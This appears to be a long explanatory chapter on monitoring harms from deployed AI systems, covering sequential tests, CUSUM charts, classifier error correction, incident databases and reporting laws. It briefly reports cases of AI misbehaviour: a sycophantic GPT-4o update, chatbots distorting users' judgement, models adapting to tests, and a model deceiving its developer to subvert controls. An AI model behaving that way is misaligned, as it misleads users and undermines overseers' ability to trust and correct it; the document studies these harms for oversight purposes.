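Without a random comparison group, a staged release only gives a developer more time to study possible harms. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) recounts that OpenAI released its language model GPT-2 in four sizes over nine months in 2019, while it and its partners studied possible harms. In 2022, Stability AI tried to release its image generator, Stable Diffusion, in stages, but somebody leaked the model after 12 days, and a developer cannot halt a release once it has lost control of the model.

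Comparing the periods before and after a release is easier but less reliable, because other things change too. Davis (2013), in *Vaccine Safety Surveillance Systems*, describes how this nearly misled the Vaccine Safety Datalink, a project in which American health insurers and the government monitor vaccines. The project tested its methods on old records of two whooping-cough vaccines. Earlier studies had led the researchers to expect fewer seizures with the newer vaccine, but the records showed more. The insurers had probably become better at recording seizures as the newer vaccine replaced the older one. Once the researchers adjusted for that trend, the newer vaccine had the lower risk.

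Sharma and colleagues found that potentially distorting conversations rose, with a jump around June 2025, but this finding has the same weakness. If Anthropic had kept a random group of users on the previous model, the difference between the groups would have shown how much the new models contributed to the rise.

A random comparison group can mislead if the new system affects the people in it. Suppose a vendor tests a pricing agent in towns that each have two of the water kiosks described earlier, and gives it to one kiosk per town. The agent raises that kiosk's price from $2 to $3. The other kiosk then raises its own price from $2 to $2.50, because that now earns it the most. Comparing the two prices gives an effect of 50 cents, but the agent has raised one price by a dollar and caused the other to rise by 50 cents. If the other kiosk had matched the $3, the comparison would have shown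 no effect.

Statisticians call this problem *interference*. It could also occur with a chatbot if users who come to believe a conspiracy theory persuade friends in the comparison group. A partial remedy is *cluster randomisation*, in which the vendor gives the agent to both kiosks in some towns and to neither in others. *Reducing Interference Bias in Online Marketplace Pricing Experiments* (2020) tested this remedy at Airbnb, where a change in the price of one listing affects bookings of others. The researchers grouped listings into clusters, then assigned each cluster at random to one of two experimental designs to measure the simpler design's error.

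Cluster randomisation reduces the effective sample size, as families of similar test prompts do, so 20 towns with a thousand sales each may count as little more than 20 independent observations. The clusters also have to be nearly self-contained, which is hard to achieve when a retail chain sets prices nationally.

### Checking repeatedly

A developer who watches live data will want to check it often, but an ordinary significance test allows for only one check. Pocock (1978), in *Size of cancer clinical trials and stopping rules*, calculated what happens when researchers repeatedly test two equally good treatments at the 5 percent level. With ten checks, the chance of at least one false alarm is 19 percent. With 100 it is 37 percent, and researchers who never stop checking are certain to get one. (Ten independent tests would give 40 percent, but each check here reuses the data from earlier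 ones.)

Pocock's solution was to make each check stricter. If researchers plan ten checks and require significance at the 1.06 percent level each time, the overall chance of a false alarm is 5 percent. In a trial with 90 percent power, ten checks require 27 percent more patients than a single test if the treatments are equal and the trial runs to the end. If the treatments differ by the amount the trial was designed to detect, ten checks require a third fewer patients on average, because the trial can stop early. Five checks achieve nearly all of that reduction.

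This method requires a fixed number of checks, but many developers would prefer to check whenever they like. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) describes a family of *sequential tests* that remain valid however often anyone checks and whatever the reason for stopping.

A simple version works like a series of bets. Suppose equal numbers of users have the old and new versions of a chatbot, and harmful replies are rare. If the versions are equally harmful, half of the harmful replies will come from each. If the new one is twice as harmful, two-thirds will come from it. The developer starts a score at 1, multiplies it by 4/3 (two-thirds divided by a half) whenever the new version gives a harmful reply, and multiplies it by 2/3 (one-third divided by a half) whenever the old one does. Each multiplier compares how likely a harmful reply is to come from that version under the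 two hypotheses.

If the versions are equally harmful, the expected score stays at 1, and the chance of its ever reaching 20 is at most one in 20. The developer can check after every reply and raise the alarm at 20 with at most a 5 percent risk of a false alarm. If the new version is twice as harmful, the score takes about 55 harmful replies on average to reach 20. With rates of 1 and 2 per 10,000, that means about 183,000 conversations with each version. A single test for an increase would need about 185,000 with each version to have an 80 percent chance of detecting it. Continuous checking therefore needs about as many conversations on average in this example, though an unlucky developer could wait much longer.

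This test works well only if the developer has correctly guessed the size of the increase. If the test is designed to detect a doubling of harm and the new version is just 20 percent more harmful, the score tends to shrink, and the alarm will probably never sound. Davis reports that when the Vaccine Safety Datalink monitored a new childhood vaccine, a test designed to detect a 20 percent increase in risk and another designed to detect a doubling gave opposite results.

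The project's statistician Martin Kulldorff then developed a test called *maxSPRT*, which estimates the increase from the data. At each check, it measures how much better that estimate fits the data than the assumption of no increase. *Adjusting for both sequential testing and systematic error in safety surveillance* explains that researchers calculate the threshold for an alarm in advance, from the planned number of checks and the expected amount of data at each. All of this assumes that old data stay the same, which *Robust Alpha Spending for Unstable Data* calls the "anchoring assumption". The assumption fails if, for example, a hospital corrects last month's records after the test has used them.

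### Cumulative-sum charts

A system may also work well for a year and then deteriorate, perhaps after an update to some other software it relies on. By then, the betting score would be close to zero and would need a long time to recover. A *cumulative-sum chart*, or CUSUM, avoids this because its score can't fall below zero. *Risk-adjusted observed minus expected cumulative sum (RA O-E CUSUM) chart* gives the version that hospitals use to monitor surgeons:

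$$X_i=\max(0,\;X_{i-1}+W_i)$$

Here $X_i$ is the score after case $i$. If $p_0$ is the normal rate of harm and $p_1$ is the rate that should trigger an alarm, then $W_i$ is $\ln(p_1/p_0)$ for a harmful case and $\ln\frac{1-p_1}{1-p_0}$ for a harmless one. If $p_0$ is 1 per 10,000 and $p_1$ is 2 per 10,000, each harmful case adds 0.69 to the score and each harmless one subtracts 0.0001. The score therefore tends to rise only when more than about 1 in 6,900 cases is harmful.

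A higher threshold makes false alarms rarer but slows detection. The standard approximations give these averages:

| Alarm threshold | Cases between false alarms | Cases needed to detect a doubling |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 6 million | 110,000 |
| 7 | 45 million | 160,000 |
| 10 | 900 million | 240,000 |

The right threshold depends on the number of cases a day. At a threshold of 5, a service with a million conversations a day would have a false alarm about every six days. At 10, it would have one about every two and a half years and would still detect a doubling in about six hours. A hospital with 200 cases a day can use the lower threshold because it would have a false alarm only about every 80 years, but it would need a year and a half to detect a doubling.

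The chart needs only one group of users because it treats the normal rate as known. It therefore has the weaknesses of any before-and-after comparison, so an alarm may mean only that the users have changed.

### How many people are harmed before the alarm

With a comparison group, detecting a doubling in the rate of harm from 1 to 2 per 10,000 takes about 235,000 cases per group, as calculated earlier. A service with a million conversations a day in each group collects that many cases in about six hours. A hospital that makes 200 decisions a day in each group needs more than three years. If ten such hospitals pooled their data, they would need about four months.

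In both the service and the hospital, the new system will have caused about 47 harmful events by then, of which about 24 would not have happened with the old one. The number of extra events is the number of cases multiplied by the difference in rates. For rare harms, the sample-size formula makes this roughly

$$7.85\times\frac{R+1}{R-1}$$

where $R$ is the new rate divided by the old one. The rates themselves cancel out, so doubling a very rare harm costs about 24 extra events before detection, and so does doubling a less rare one. Smaller increases do more damage before anyone notices them. If the new system is 20 percent more harmful, there will be about 86 extra events, and if it is 10 percent more harmful, about 165.

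Common harms, such as a gap in hiring rates, also build up before an auditor can detect them. An auditor needs about 385 applicants from each group to detect a ten-point gap, and by then the disadvantaged group will have lost about 39 places because of the screener. Detecting a two-point gap takes about 9,800 applicants from each group, by which time the group will have lost about 196 places.

These figures assume that the developer learns about each harm immediately. Suppose instead that it takes 30 days to find out whether a conversation led to harm. A service with a million conversations a day in the new group would have about 30 million conversations before it could act, and about 3,000 extra people would come to harm. If it started with 10,000 a day in each group, it would need about 54 days, but only about 54 extra people would come to harm. A small first stage is most valuable when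 outcomes are slow to appear.

Vaccines again show how a delay in detecting harm can expose more people to it. Rotashield, a vaccine against a stomach virus, became available in the United States in late 1998. By July 1999, doctors and parents had reported cases of intussusception, in which part of the bowel slides inside another part. Later studies found that the risk was more than 20 times as high 3 to 14 days after vaccination as in unvaccinated infants. More than 500,000 infants had received the vaccine by the time the manufacturer withdrew it. According to Davis, when researchers later replayed the records as if they had arrived weekly, their monitoring system detected the problem fairly easily.

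### When the classifier makes mistakes

Most monitors of AI systems rely on an automated classifier to label cases. When harm is rare, most of the classifier's flags may be wrong, as with the medical test described earlier. Suppose 0.05 percent of replies are harmful, and the classifier flags 80 percent of those (its *sensitivity*) and 0.1 percent of harmless ones (its *false-positive rate*). Of a million replies, 500 are harmful, and the classifier flags 400 of them. It also flags about 1,000 of the 999,500 harmless replies. So about 70 percent of its flags are false, and it flags 0.14 percent of all replies, nearly three times the true rate of harm.

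A developer who knows the classifier's error rates can work backwards. If $\theta$ is the true rate, $r$ the sensitivity and $f$ the false-positive rate, the share of flagged replies is $F = r\theta + f(1-\theta)$. Solving for $\theta$ gives the *Rogan–Gladen correction*, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives for AI judges:

$$\theta=\frac{F-f}{r-f}$$

In the example, this is (0.14 − 0.1)/(80 − 0.1), with every figure in percent, which recovers the true rate of 0.05 percent.

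The correction is very sensitive to the false-positive rate. The estimate would fall by half if that rate were really 0.12 percent and rise by half if it were 0.08 percent. To measure the rate to within 0.02 percentage points, people would have to label about 96,000 harmless replies. The error rates must also apply to the cases in question. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) measured a judge's errors on 164 pairs of items from scientific peer reviews and applied them to 65,704 pairs. The larger set included pairs from two human reviewers, a type missing from the 164, and the paper calls its assumption that the error rates carry over "plausible but untested".

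No correction works if the classifier flags nothing. *Catching One in Five* (2026), which examines an AI judge of customer-service-style transaction agents, reports that the judge flagged nothing in one dataset, so without human labels the true rate could have been anything.

Changes over time are also hard to interpret. If the true rate in the example doubled, the share of flagged replies would rise only from 0.14 to 0.18 percent. Detecting the doubling would take about 157,000 replies per group, compared with about 47,000 with perfect labels. If an update to the classifier raised its false-positive rate from 0.1 to 0.14 percent, the share of flagged replies would rise by the same amount with no change in harm.

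Pinterest guards against this by having people label a random part of each day's sample, to keep its estimates of the classifier's errors up to date. Dobi and colleagues apply the correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate of violations, or when the classifier's results differ from people's by nearly as much as the smallest change the monitor can reliably detect. They also report that in many policy areas, most of the daily variation comes from inconsistent labelling and changes in subject matter, so adding labels doesn't help much. *CENTRY* (2026) describes a newer method that combines many automated labels with a few true ones in a sequential test, to detect harmful changes while limiting false alarms.

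### Finding patterns in private conversations

A classifier can only count harms that someone has defined. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain and colleagues, 2024) describes how Anthropic looks for unexpected patterns without staff reading users' conversations. A language model summarises each conversation and leaves out personal details. Software then groups similar summaries, and a model writes a title and description for each group. The system discards groups with too few users or conversations, and another model removes any group whose description still contains private information.

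In a test on 19,476 artificial conversations, Clio assigned 94 percent to the right category, compared with 5 percent for random guessing. Processing 100,000 conversations costs about $49. Tamkin and colleagues audited 5,000 conversations and found no private information in the final descriptions, but they offer no mathematical guarantee of privacy, which is difficult to provide for free text. *CLIOPATRA* (2026) studies how an attacker might extract private information from such summaries.

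Anthropic has used Clio to find misuse that was visible only in aggregate. Many accounts were asking Claude for search-engine keywords on the same topic. No individual conversation broke the rules, but the accounts were part of a coordinated operation, and Anthropic removed them. To find such misuse, Anthropic switches off some of Clio's privacy protections in safety investigations. It keeps small groups of conversations that would otherwise be discarded and lets a few authorised staff trace results to individual accounts.

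Clio can also show which topics a classifier gets wrong. Anthropic's safety classifiers had wrongly flagged people asking for help with their CVs and Dungeons & Dragons players discussing monsters' combat statistics, and had often missed translations of sexually explicit text. The Rogan–Gladen correction assumes a single pair of error rates, so its estimate can be wrong if one of these topics becomes more popular.

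Tamkin and colleagues warn that Clio cannot prove a pattern is absent and is no use for finding a single extreme case. Clio also has no data on what people do after a conversation, so it might show that thousands of people are asking about break-ups, but not how many later regret following the advice.

### Data that no single company has

In March 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field based on three workshops and 87 papers. It found broad agreement that monitoring is necessary but little agreement on how to do it. Practitioners lacked trusted standards, baselines and thresholds for action, and often had no reliable record of correct answers to compare a system's output with. They also disagreed about who should do the monitoring.

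Participants also wanted to know who was using a system, such as children or doctors, without identifying anyone. Not knowing this is a serious problem for detecting comparative harms, because a developer that removes all personal details from its logs can't compare groups. Asking users to volunteer the information helps only partly. If 40 percent of applicants state their ethnicity, an audit needs two and a half times as many applicants as it would if everyone did. The measured difference between groups may still be wrong, however many applicants there are, if those who don't state their ethnicity fare differently from those who do.

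Other information is spread across several companies. The developer of a model may not know what its business customers use it for, and those customers can't see how the model works. Vadlamani and colleagues note that outside researchers usually see only a system's inputs and outputs. A pricing vendor sees its own clients' prices but perhaps not their rivals' costs. If someone confides in three chatbots from different companies, each company sees only part of what they said. Rao and colleagues add that companies may be legally unable to share logs without users' consent, or may have promised their business customers not to share them.

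The Vaccine Safety Datalink offers a partial solution. Its insurers, which together cover more than nine million people, keep patients' records on their own computers. A coordinating centre sends each insurer the same program, and each returns only a small weekly table with counts of vaccinations and illnesses by age and sex. Employers could report applications and rejections in the same way, by job and by group. The combined samples would be large enough to detect gaps between groups that no single employer could detect alone.

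Weekly totals wouldn't show how many applicants had been rejected by every employer, because that requires a way to recognise the same applicant in different companies' records. They also wouldn't show how sellers respond to one another's prices. Somebody would need each seller's prices in the order they were set, and competitors that exchange such data risk breaking antitrust law, so a regulator would be a safer recipient.

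### Who bears the risk

Monitoring makes the public part of an experiment, usually without asking them. In *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025), METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, makes a related objection to developing powerful models in secret, which puts people at risk "without the public's knowledge or consent". It points out that before any release, thieves could steal a model, employees could misuse it, or the model could pursue goals of its own. Monitoring public use would come too late for these risks. METR recommends testing models earlier and monitoring how companies use them internally.

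The opposing argument is that no laboratory test can reproduce the conditions of real use. Rao and colleagues call tests in controlled environments "inherently limited" because they leave out the variety of real interactions. Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (2026), add that developers and models adapt to the tests, so good scores gradually become a weaker guide to behaviour in use. Without data from after release, nobody can tell how much weaker they have become. But Gasser and colleagues warn that monitoring can become less reliable in the same way, as companies learn what the monitors look for.

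The case for testing before release is strongest for severe, irreversible events that a reviewer could recognise. If a chatbot's instructions for making a poison could kill hundreds of people, detecting the problem after even one such event is too late. The case is also strong for hiring gaps that show up in past applications. If a supplier could have found a ten-point gap by running its system on last year's applications, it has no good reason to let 39 more people lose their places while monitoring produces the same evidence. Monitoring is still necessary to detect gaps that arise only with new applicants or from how employers use the scores.

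The case for monitoring is stronger for pricing, because simulations can't show how real rivals will respond. Customers lose money while regulators gather evidence, but companies can at least refund it. But only people with access to the whole market can monitor it well.

Gradual harm from chatbots is the hardest kind to detect because trials before release are too short and monitoring conversations afterward doesn't measure what happens to the user. A developer could instead randomly assign volunteers to use either the old or the new model for a year after release, and survey them regularly about their beliefs and relationships. However, everyone else who used the new model during that year would face the same risk as the volunteers assigned to it, without having agreed to it.

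## Incident reports and what their counts can show

Most of the monitoring described so far depends on records that only a developer or its customers hold. Regulators, journalists and researchers usually have to rely on *incident reports*, in which somebody describes a harm that an AI system seems to have caused. Someone has to notice something wrong before they can report it, and when a harm shows only in aggregate, there may be nothing for any one person to notice.

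### How an event becomes a record

The AI Incident Database is a public archive of harms and near misses involving AI. Each report in it is a source document, such as a news article or a court filing, and several reports may describe one incident. In 2024 the database had more than 3,000 reports of about 750 incidents (Paeth, Atherton and colleagues, 2024, *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database*). By May 2026 it had collected 6,173 reports (McGregor, 2026, *The Next 6,173 AI Incident Reports*).

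An editor decides whether each submitted document describes an incident. Atherton and McGregor (2026), in *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database*, tell editors to look for a specific event, an identifiable AI system that helped cause it, harm or near harm, and adequate evidence. To judge causation, the editor asks whether the harm would probably have happened in much the same way without the AI. If the incident is already in the database, the editor adds the document to the existing record.

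A driverless car that hits a cyclist meets these conditions easily, but the hiring screener with the ten-point gap does not, because nobody can tell whether the gap caused any particular applicant to lose a place. Under the guide, if a source presents only a statistical disparity, without identifiable events, editors should file it as an "issue".

The database defines an issue as a harm that "has yet to occur or be detected". The gaps that Bommasani and colleagues found in the pymetrics data had already occurred, and the researchers detected them, but their study would probably still count as an issue. A lawsuit over similar gaps might count as an incident because, under the guide, a class action can reveal an ongoing incident. Whether the database records a disparity as an incident may therefore depend on whether anyone has sued.

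The editors are aware of the problem. Paeth and colleagues ask what a reporting system should do when a harm is "an emergent effect distributed across thousands of people" and may not be visible in any one of them. One of their examples is a claim that YouTube recommended videos about election fraud more often to people who already doubted the election result. It is unclear whether any individual viewer was harmed, though the recommendations may have damaged public debate. The editors included the case but consider such incidents the hardest to analyse and compare.

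The number of incidents in the database is a poor guide to the number of people harmed, because it can be unclear how many incidents to count even when the victims are known. In the Netherlands, a discriminatory algorithm contributed to false fraud accusations against families who received childcare benefits. Many children went into foster care, and the government resigned. This is one incident in the database, although an editor could have created a record for every family. Another record covers a federal investigation into more than a dozen fatal crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot.

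### What makes the counts rise

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an association of mostly wealthy countries, runs a larger and more automated monitor. It uses a service that processes over 150,000 news articles a day and groups those about the same event, according to the OECD's *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor*. In late April 2026, the monitor listed about 14,557 incidents and hazards. This total is not comparable with the AI Incident Database's count of incidents because it includes hazards, which are things that could have led to harm.

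A count of incidents drawn from the news can rise because AI is doing more harm, because more people are using it, or because newspapers are covering it more. The OECD tries to correct for coverage by dividing the number of incidents by the number of all AI-related events in the news. *AI incidents analysis and trends* (2026) reports that incidents have increased but their share of these events has stayed stable, whereas the website of the OECD's incident monitor describes the share as falling.

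A fall in the share of AI news that reports incidents does not show that AI is becoming safer. Suppose newspapers cover 1,000 AI events in one year, and 100 of them are incidents. The next year, a boom in product launches raises the total to 3,000 events, of which 200 are incidents. The share falls from 10 to 6.7 percent even though the number of incidents has doubled. OECD's *Trends in AI incidents and hazards reported by the media* (2026) divides the incidents into 14 themes and tracks each theme's share of the coverage. These shares have a similar weakness, since the share of privacy incidents could fall just because deepfakes had become more common.

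To turn an incident count into a rate of harm, a researcher needs to know how widely the product is used. If a chatbot with a billion users produces 50 incidents and a rival with 50 million users produces ten, the first has five times as many incidents but a quarter of the rate per user. Even this comparison assumes that both products' failures are equally likely to reach the news. Atherton and McGregor expect the database to over-represent prominent companies, wealthy countries and events reported in English. They expect it to miss more of the harms that happen inside private organisations or in routine administration, and most hiring decisions fit both descriptions.

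Changes to the records can also affect the counts. If editors merge two entries for the same company, its total rises without any new incident. The database also includes deliberate misuse, so an image generator that works as its developer intended adds to the total when somebody uses it for fraud. The guide warns researchers not to treat the counts as comparative safety rates unless they have a sound measure of exposure and account for what the database misses.

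### How drug regulators find signals

Drug regulators have long had to interpret reports of harm without knowing how many people were exposed. Doctors, patients and manufacturers report suspected side effects to national and international databases. *A Review of Statistical Methods for Spontaneous Reporting System Data Mining* (Tan, Markatou and Chakraborty, 2026) explains that these databases contain little information about how many people took each drug, and that many side effects go unreported. Analysts therefore compare the reports about one drug with the reports about others.

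Suppose a database holds 1,000 reports about one product, of which 40 mention liver damage. Of 10,000 reports about all other products, 100 mention it. The *proportional reporting ratio* is the first proportion divided by the second:

$$\frac{40/1{,}000}{100/10{,}000}=\frac{4\%}{1\%}=4$$

The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 2.8 to 5.7, so chance is an unlikely explanation. (Tan and colleagues define the ratio the other way round. They compare the product's share of liver damage reports with its share of all other reports, which gives about 3.2.)

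A ratio of 4 does not mean that people who take the product are four times as likely to suffer liver damage, because the 40 reports could come from 10,000 users or from 10 million. The ratio also depends on what else people report. If the manufacturer fixed an unrelated problem and the product's other reports fell from 960 to 480, the ratio would rise to 7.7 without any increase in liver damage. The same would happen if a news story led twice as many people to report liver damage.

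A high ratio also does not establish the cause, because doctors may prescribe the product mainly to people whose livers are already at risk. It is a reason to investigate, for example by reading individual reports and comparing the medical records of people who did and did not take the product. The US Food and Drug Administration has a separate system, Sentinel, that uses insurance claims to look for side effects.

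Analysts could apply the same ratio to complaints about AI products, such as reports that a chatbot told someone to stop taking medication. But the ratio would reveal little about a harm that all the products share. If every chatbot makes its users dependent, and complaints about dependence make up 5 percent of the reports about each one, every chatbot's ratio is 1.

### Pooling complaints about one system

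In *From Individual Experience to Collective Evidence*, Dai and colleagues propose pooling reports about a single system and testing whether any group files more than its share. This could reveal a comparative harm even if none of its victims can see it. An applicant would only have to report a rejection that seemed unfair, without knowing how anyone else had fared.

Suppose women make up 40 percent of a screener's applicants but file 70 percent of the reports, which is 1.75 times their share. This might be because the screener treats women worse, or because women are more willing to report. Dai and colleagues deal with the second possibility by assuming a limit on it. Let $\beta$ be the group's share of reports divided by its share of applicants, and let $b$ be the most by which the group's number of reports per harmful decision could exceed the average for all applicants. Then

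$$\text{relative risk}\geq\frac{\beta}{b}$$

where relative risk is the group's rate of harm divided by the average rate. If $b$ is 1.25, women's risk is at least 1.75/1.25, or 1.4 times the average. The test is sequential and includes a Bonferroni correction for the number of groups, so whoever runs the system can check it after every report.

Dai and colleagues tried the method on American reports of myocarditis after COVID-19 vaccination, in the order they arrived. They divided people into 29 groups by age and sex and allowed a 10 percent chance of any false alarm. On March 23, 2021, after 61 reports, one version of the test, similar to the betting score described earlier, flagged men aged 18 to 29 as accounting for more than twice their share of the reports. Studies confirmed the pattern later. But the researchers knew to look for myocarditis because doctors had already published individual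 cases, and analysts at the time might have known for the same reason.

The second trial used data on mortgage applications to three large American lenders in 2019. No complaints were available, so Dai and colleagues simulated them in three ways. They counted a denial as harmful if the applicant had a healthy level of debt relative to income, and divided applicants into 115 groups by race, age and sex. When set to flag groups that filed more than 1.2 times their share of reports, the test needed an average of 638 reports to raise an alarm if applicants with healthy finances were the most likely to report a denial, 519 if everyone who was denied reported it, and 403 if those with the worst finances were the most likely to report. The first group it flagged had, on average, a true risk of 1.65 to 1.7 times the overall rate.

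These results are encouraging, but the simulations also show that the test depends heavily on the limit $b$. When everyone who was denied a loan reported it, one group still filed 2.3 times as many reports per harmful denial as the average, because so many of its denials went to people with weak finances. An administrator who assumed a limit of 1.25 would have been badly wrong. With a limit of 2.3, a group that filed 1.8 times its share of reports might face a lower risk than average. A faster but less rigorous version of the test went wrong in one simulation, where the groups it flagged first had an average risk only 1.05 times the overall rate.

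The administrator must also know what share of applicants each group makes up, and many developers don't know this. The test can detect only differences between groups. If both water kiosks raise their price to $3, every customer overpays, but no group may be over-represented among the complaints. A person whose judgement a chatbot has slowly distorted may be satisfied with it and never complain.

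In *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation*, Dai and colleagues extend the idea to any kind of problem with a system. They contrast two American databases. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau passes each complaint to the bank concerned, which must respond, but the researchers know of no enforcement or legislation that resulted from patterns in the complaints. Vaccine regulators look for patterns across reports and have found many side effects that way.

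Dai and colleagues also suggest that social media served as a crude way to pool reports when OpenAI withdrew its flattering update to GPT-4o. The flattery affected many people and was easy to mock in a screenshot. At about the same time, Reddit posts described users who had developed spiritual delusions over weeks of conversation, but these didn't prompt a comparable public response. Dai and colleagues speculate that this was partly because Reddit and magazine features present such cases as individual stories, though they accept that the delusions were also harder to fix.

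Even with a formal reporting system, people might organise false complaints or not bother to report at all, and a developer that ran the system could ignore the results. For prices, collecting transaction data may work better than collecting complaints. FairFare, a project that gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers, produced statistics that helped the drivers organise and led to legislation.

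### Disengagements, crashes and miles

Car crashes are easier to count than gaps in hiring or changes in judgement because they are recognisable events. Even so, the data on automated cars differ greatly in what they can show. California used to rely on *disengagements*, moments when automated driving stopped and the test driver took over. Companies testing cars on its public roads had to report every disengagement and the miles they drove, so anyone can calculate a rate.

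A company that tests on difficult streets, or tells its drivers to take over at the first sign of trouble, may report more disengagements than a rival with more dangerous cars. The reports also left out some testing, such as tests on private roads or outside California. According to *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, the state never meant the reports for ranking companies, and it has since widened its reporting rules.

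The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration, the federal regulator, requires companies to report certain crashes. Crashes are closer to what the public cares about than disengagements. But a company with more cars on the road will tend to have more crashes, and the reports do not include the miles driven, which are needed to adjust for this. Some companies also have better access to information about their cars' crashes than others, early reports may be incomplete, and several reports may describe the same crash.

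A third approach divides crashes by miles and compares the result with human drivers. An early study covered 7.14 million miles driven by Waymo's cars without a human driver. Waymo's latest analysis covers more than 270 million driverless miles through June 2026. It found that the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers, according to Fortune (2026), in *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans...*. Chance is an implausible explanation over that many miles, since Kalra and Paddock calculated that 161 million would be enough to demonstrate a 20 percent reduction in injuries.

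The result still depends on which human drivers the fleet is compared with. Suppose people have four injury crashes per million miles on city streets and one per million on motorways, and a driverless fleet that stays in the city has two. The fleet's crash rate is 50 percent lower than that of people on the same streets, but 20 percent lower than that of people who drive half their miles on motorways. A fair comparison has to match the places, types of road and driving conditions. It also needs the same definition of a crash and equally complete records. If people fail to report some minor crashes while a fleet's sensors record all of its own, an uncorrected comparison will overstate the fleet's crash rate relative to people's.

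Only the company has complete records of its cars' mileage, and it has an interest in the result. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* recommends that companies disclose the methods of such studies and that independent researchers repeat the analysis where possible. It does not conclude that the studies are invalid, since outsiders could not have done them without the company's data.

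### Which harms the law makes reportable

The EU's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems, such as hiring software, to monitor how those systems perform in use. They must also report *serious incidents*, normally within 15 days of learning about them. An incident is serious if it leads to a death, serious harm to health, property or the environment, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, or a breach of EU law that protects fundamental rights. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents too.

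The duties for general-purpose models began to apply in August 2025. The Act as adopted set August 2, 2026 as the start date for most rules on high-risk systems. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing those rules for uses such as hiring until December 2027 at the latest.

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires developers of the most advanced models to report "critical safety incidents" to the state. The term covers harm from catastrophic risks, meaning risks of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The theft of a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, counts only if it leads to harm such as death or injury. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, builds on California's law and gives developers 72 hours to report.

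| Harm | Reportable under the EU AI Act? | Reportable under SB 53? |
|---|---|---|
| A screener disadvantages one group | Possibly, if it breaches equality law | No |
| A pricing agent helps to keep prices high | Almost certainly not | No |
| A chatbot gradually distorts users' judgement | Only if it seriously harms someone's health | Almost certainly not |

The screener comes closest, because EU law prohibits indirect discrimination, the European counterpart of disparate impact. But a gap in selection rates is not a breach if the employer can justify it. Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, argue that this part of the definition is not yet practical to apply. A developer would first have to list the relevant legal obligations, work out what would breach each one, and find signs of a breach in its own data. A supplier that never compares groups would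 find nothing to report. Colorado took a more direct approach in 2024, passing a law that required companies to report algorithmic discrimination, but the legislature later postponed it.

Retail pricing software is not on the EU's high-risk list, and paying too much for water does not fit any of the definitions of a serious incident. California's SB 53 has a $1 billion threshold but no provision for adding incidents together. An agent that overcharged 100 million customers by $11 each would cost them $1.1 billion, but they would lose it in 100 million separate purchases.

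A chatbot's contribution to one user's suicide could be a serious incident under the EU definition, if the developer learned of it and the causal link was reasonably likely. Most gradual changes in judgement would not be reportable, because they do not seriously harm health and have no clear date. California's single-incident limit would exclude even severe harm that built up separately in many users.

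Gomez and colleagues show that recognisable events can also fall below the thresholds. A cyberattack that exposed 10,000 people's data and caused them documented psychological harm would meet neither of California's numerical thresholds. The only trigger they found in SB 53 that does not require harm is a model deceiving its developer to subvert its controls.

### Reporting rates instead of events

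One proposed reform would add related incidents together. EU financial firms already have to do this for computer failures with the same root cause. The EU thresholds are also much lower than California's, and include effects on more than 100,000 clients and losses above €100,000. Gomez and colleagues built a similar rule for combining incidents into a framework for deciding which AI incidents need an international response, then tried it on ten real cases.

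Combining separate incidents mattered most in two of the cases. In one, people used the chatbot Grok to make sexualised images of others without their consent, at a peak of about 6,700 an hour. The other was psychological harm to chatbot users. The paper reports that both cases passed the framework's severity test, which requires level 4 out of 5, once their incidents were combined, but that neither reached level 4 in any single category of harm. Evidently, combining incidents does not settle how severe the total is.

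Gomez and colleagues propose *tolerance-based monitoring* for ongoing harms. Financial firms track their total fraud losses and escalate when these exceed a set limit, rather than treating every fraudulent payment as an emergency. AI developers would similarly agree on categories of harm, measure each one continuously, and alert the authorities if a rate rose sharply or crossed a threshold.

The measurements are far from ready for this. OpenAI has estimated that about 0.07 percent of ChatGPT's weekly users, around 500,000 people, show possible signs of a mental health crisis such as psychosis or mania. Anthropic's researchers measured the potential for distorted judgement in conversations with Claude. These categories overlap but differ, and both were measured in one-off studies. OpenAI's figure also doesn't show how many of those people would have been ill without ChatGPT.

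Looking only for changes would also miss a harm present from the start. A screener with a steady ten-point gap would never depart from its baseline, and neither would two pricing agents that had kept the price at $3 since their first week. The authorities would also need fixed limits based on an outside standard, such as an acceptable impact ratio or an estimate of the competitive price.

Other reforms are better suited to recognisable events. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) draws lessons from nine safety-critical industries, including how to combine mandatory thresholds with voluntary reports and near misses. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, has suggested a safety board to investigate the root causes of major incidents. The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built One* describes a working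 demonstration of a shared system for reporting flaws and incidents.

The main argument against wider duties is that nobody could process the reports. Cebrian, Gómez and Fernández Llorca (2025), in *Supervision policies can shape long-term risk management in general-purpose AI models*, expect the volume of reports about risks and incidents to exceed supervisors' capacity. For a large chatbot, the figures from Sharma and colleagues imply 76,000 conversations a day with severe potential for reality distortion. At one minute each, reading them would take about 160 people working eight hours a day, and they could easily overlook an urgent case. Gomez and colleagues make the related point that an alert becomes meaningless if a harm that never stops always triggers it.

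A duty to report known harms may also discourage companies from looking for them. A developer that studies its users' mental health will find cases to report, while a less careful rival will have none to report. And detecting gaps between groups requires data on race, sex or health that many users would prefer a company not to hold.

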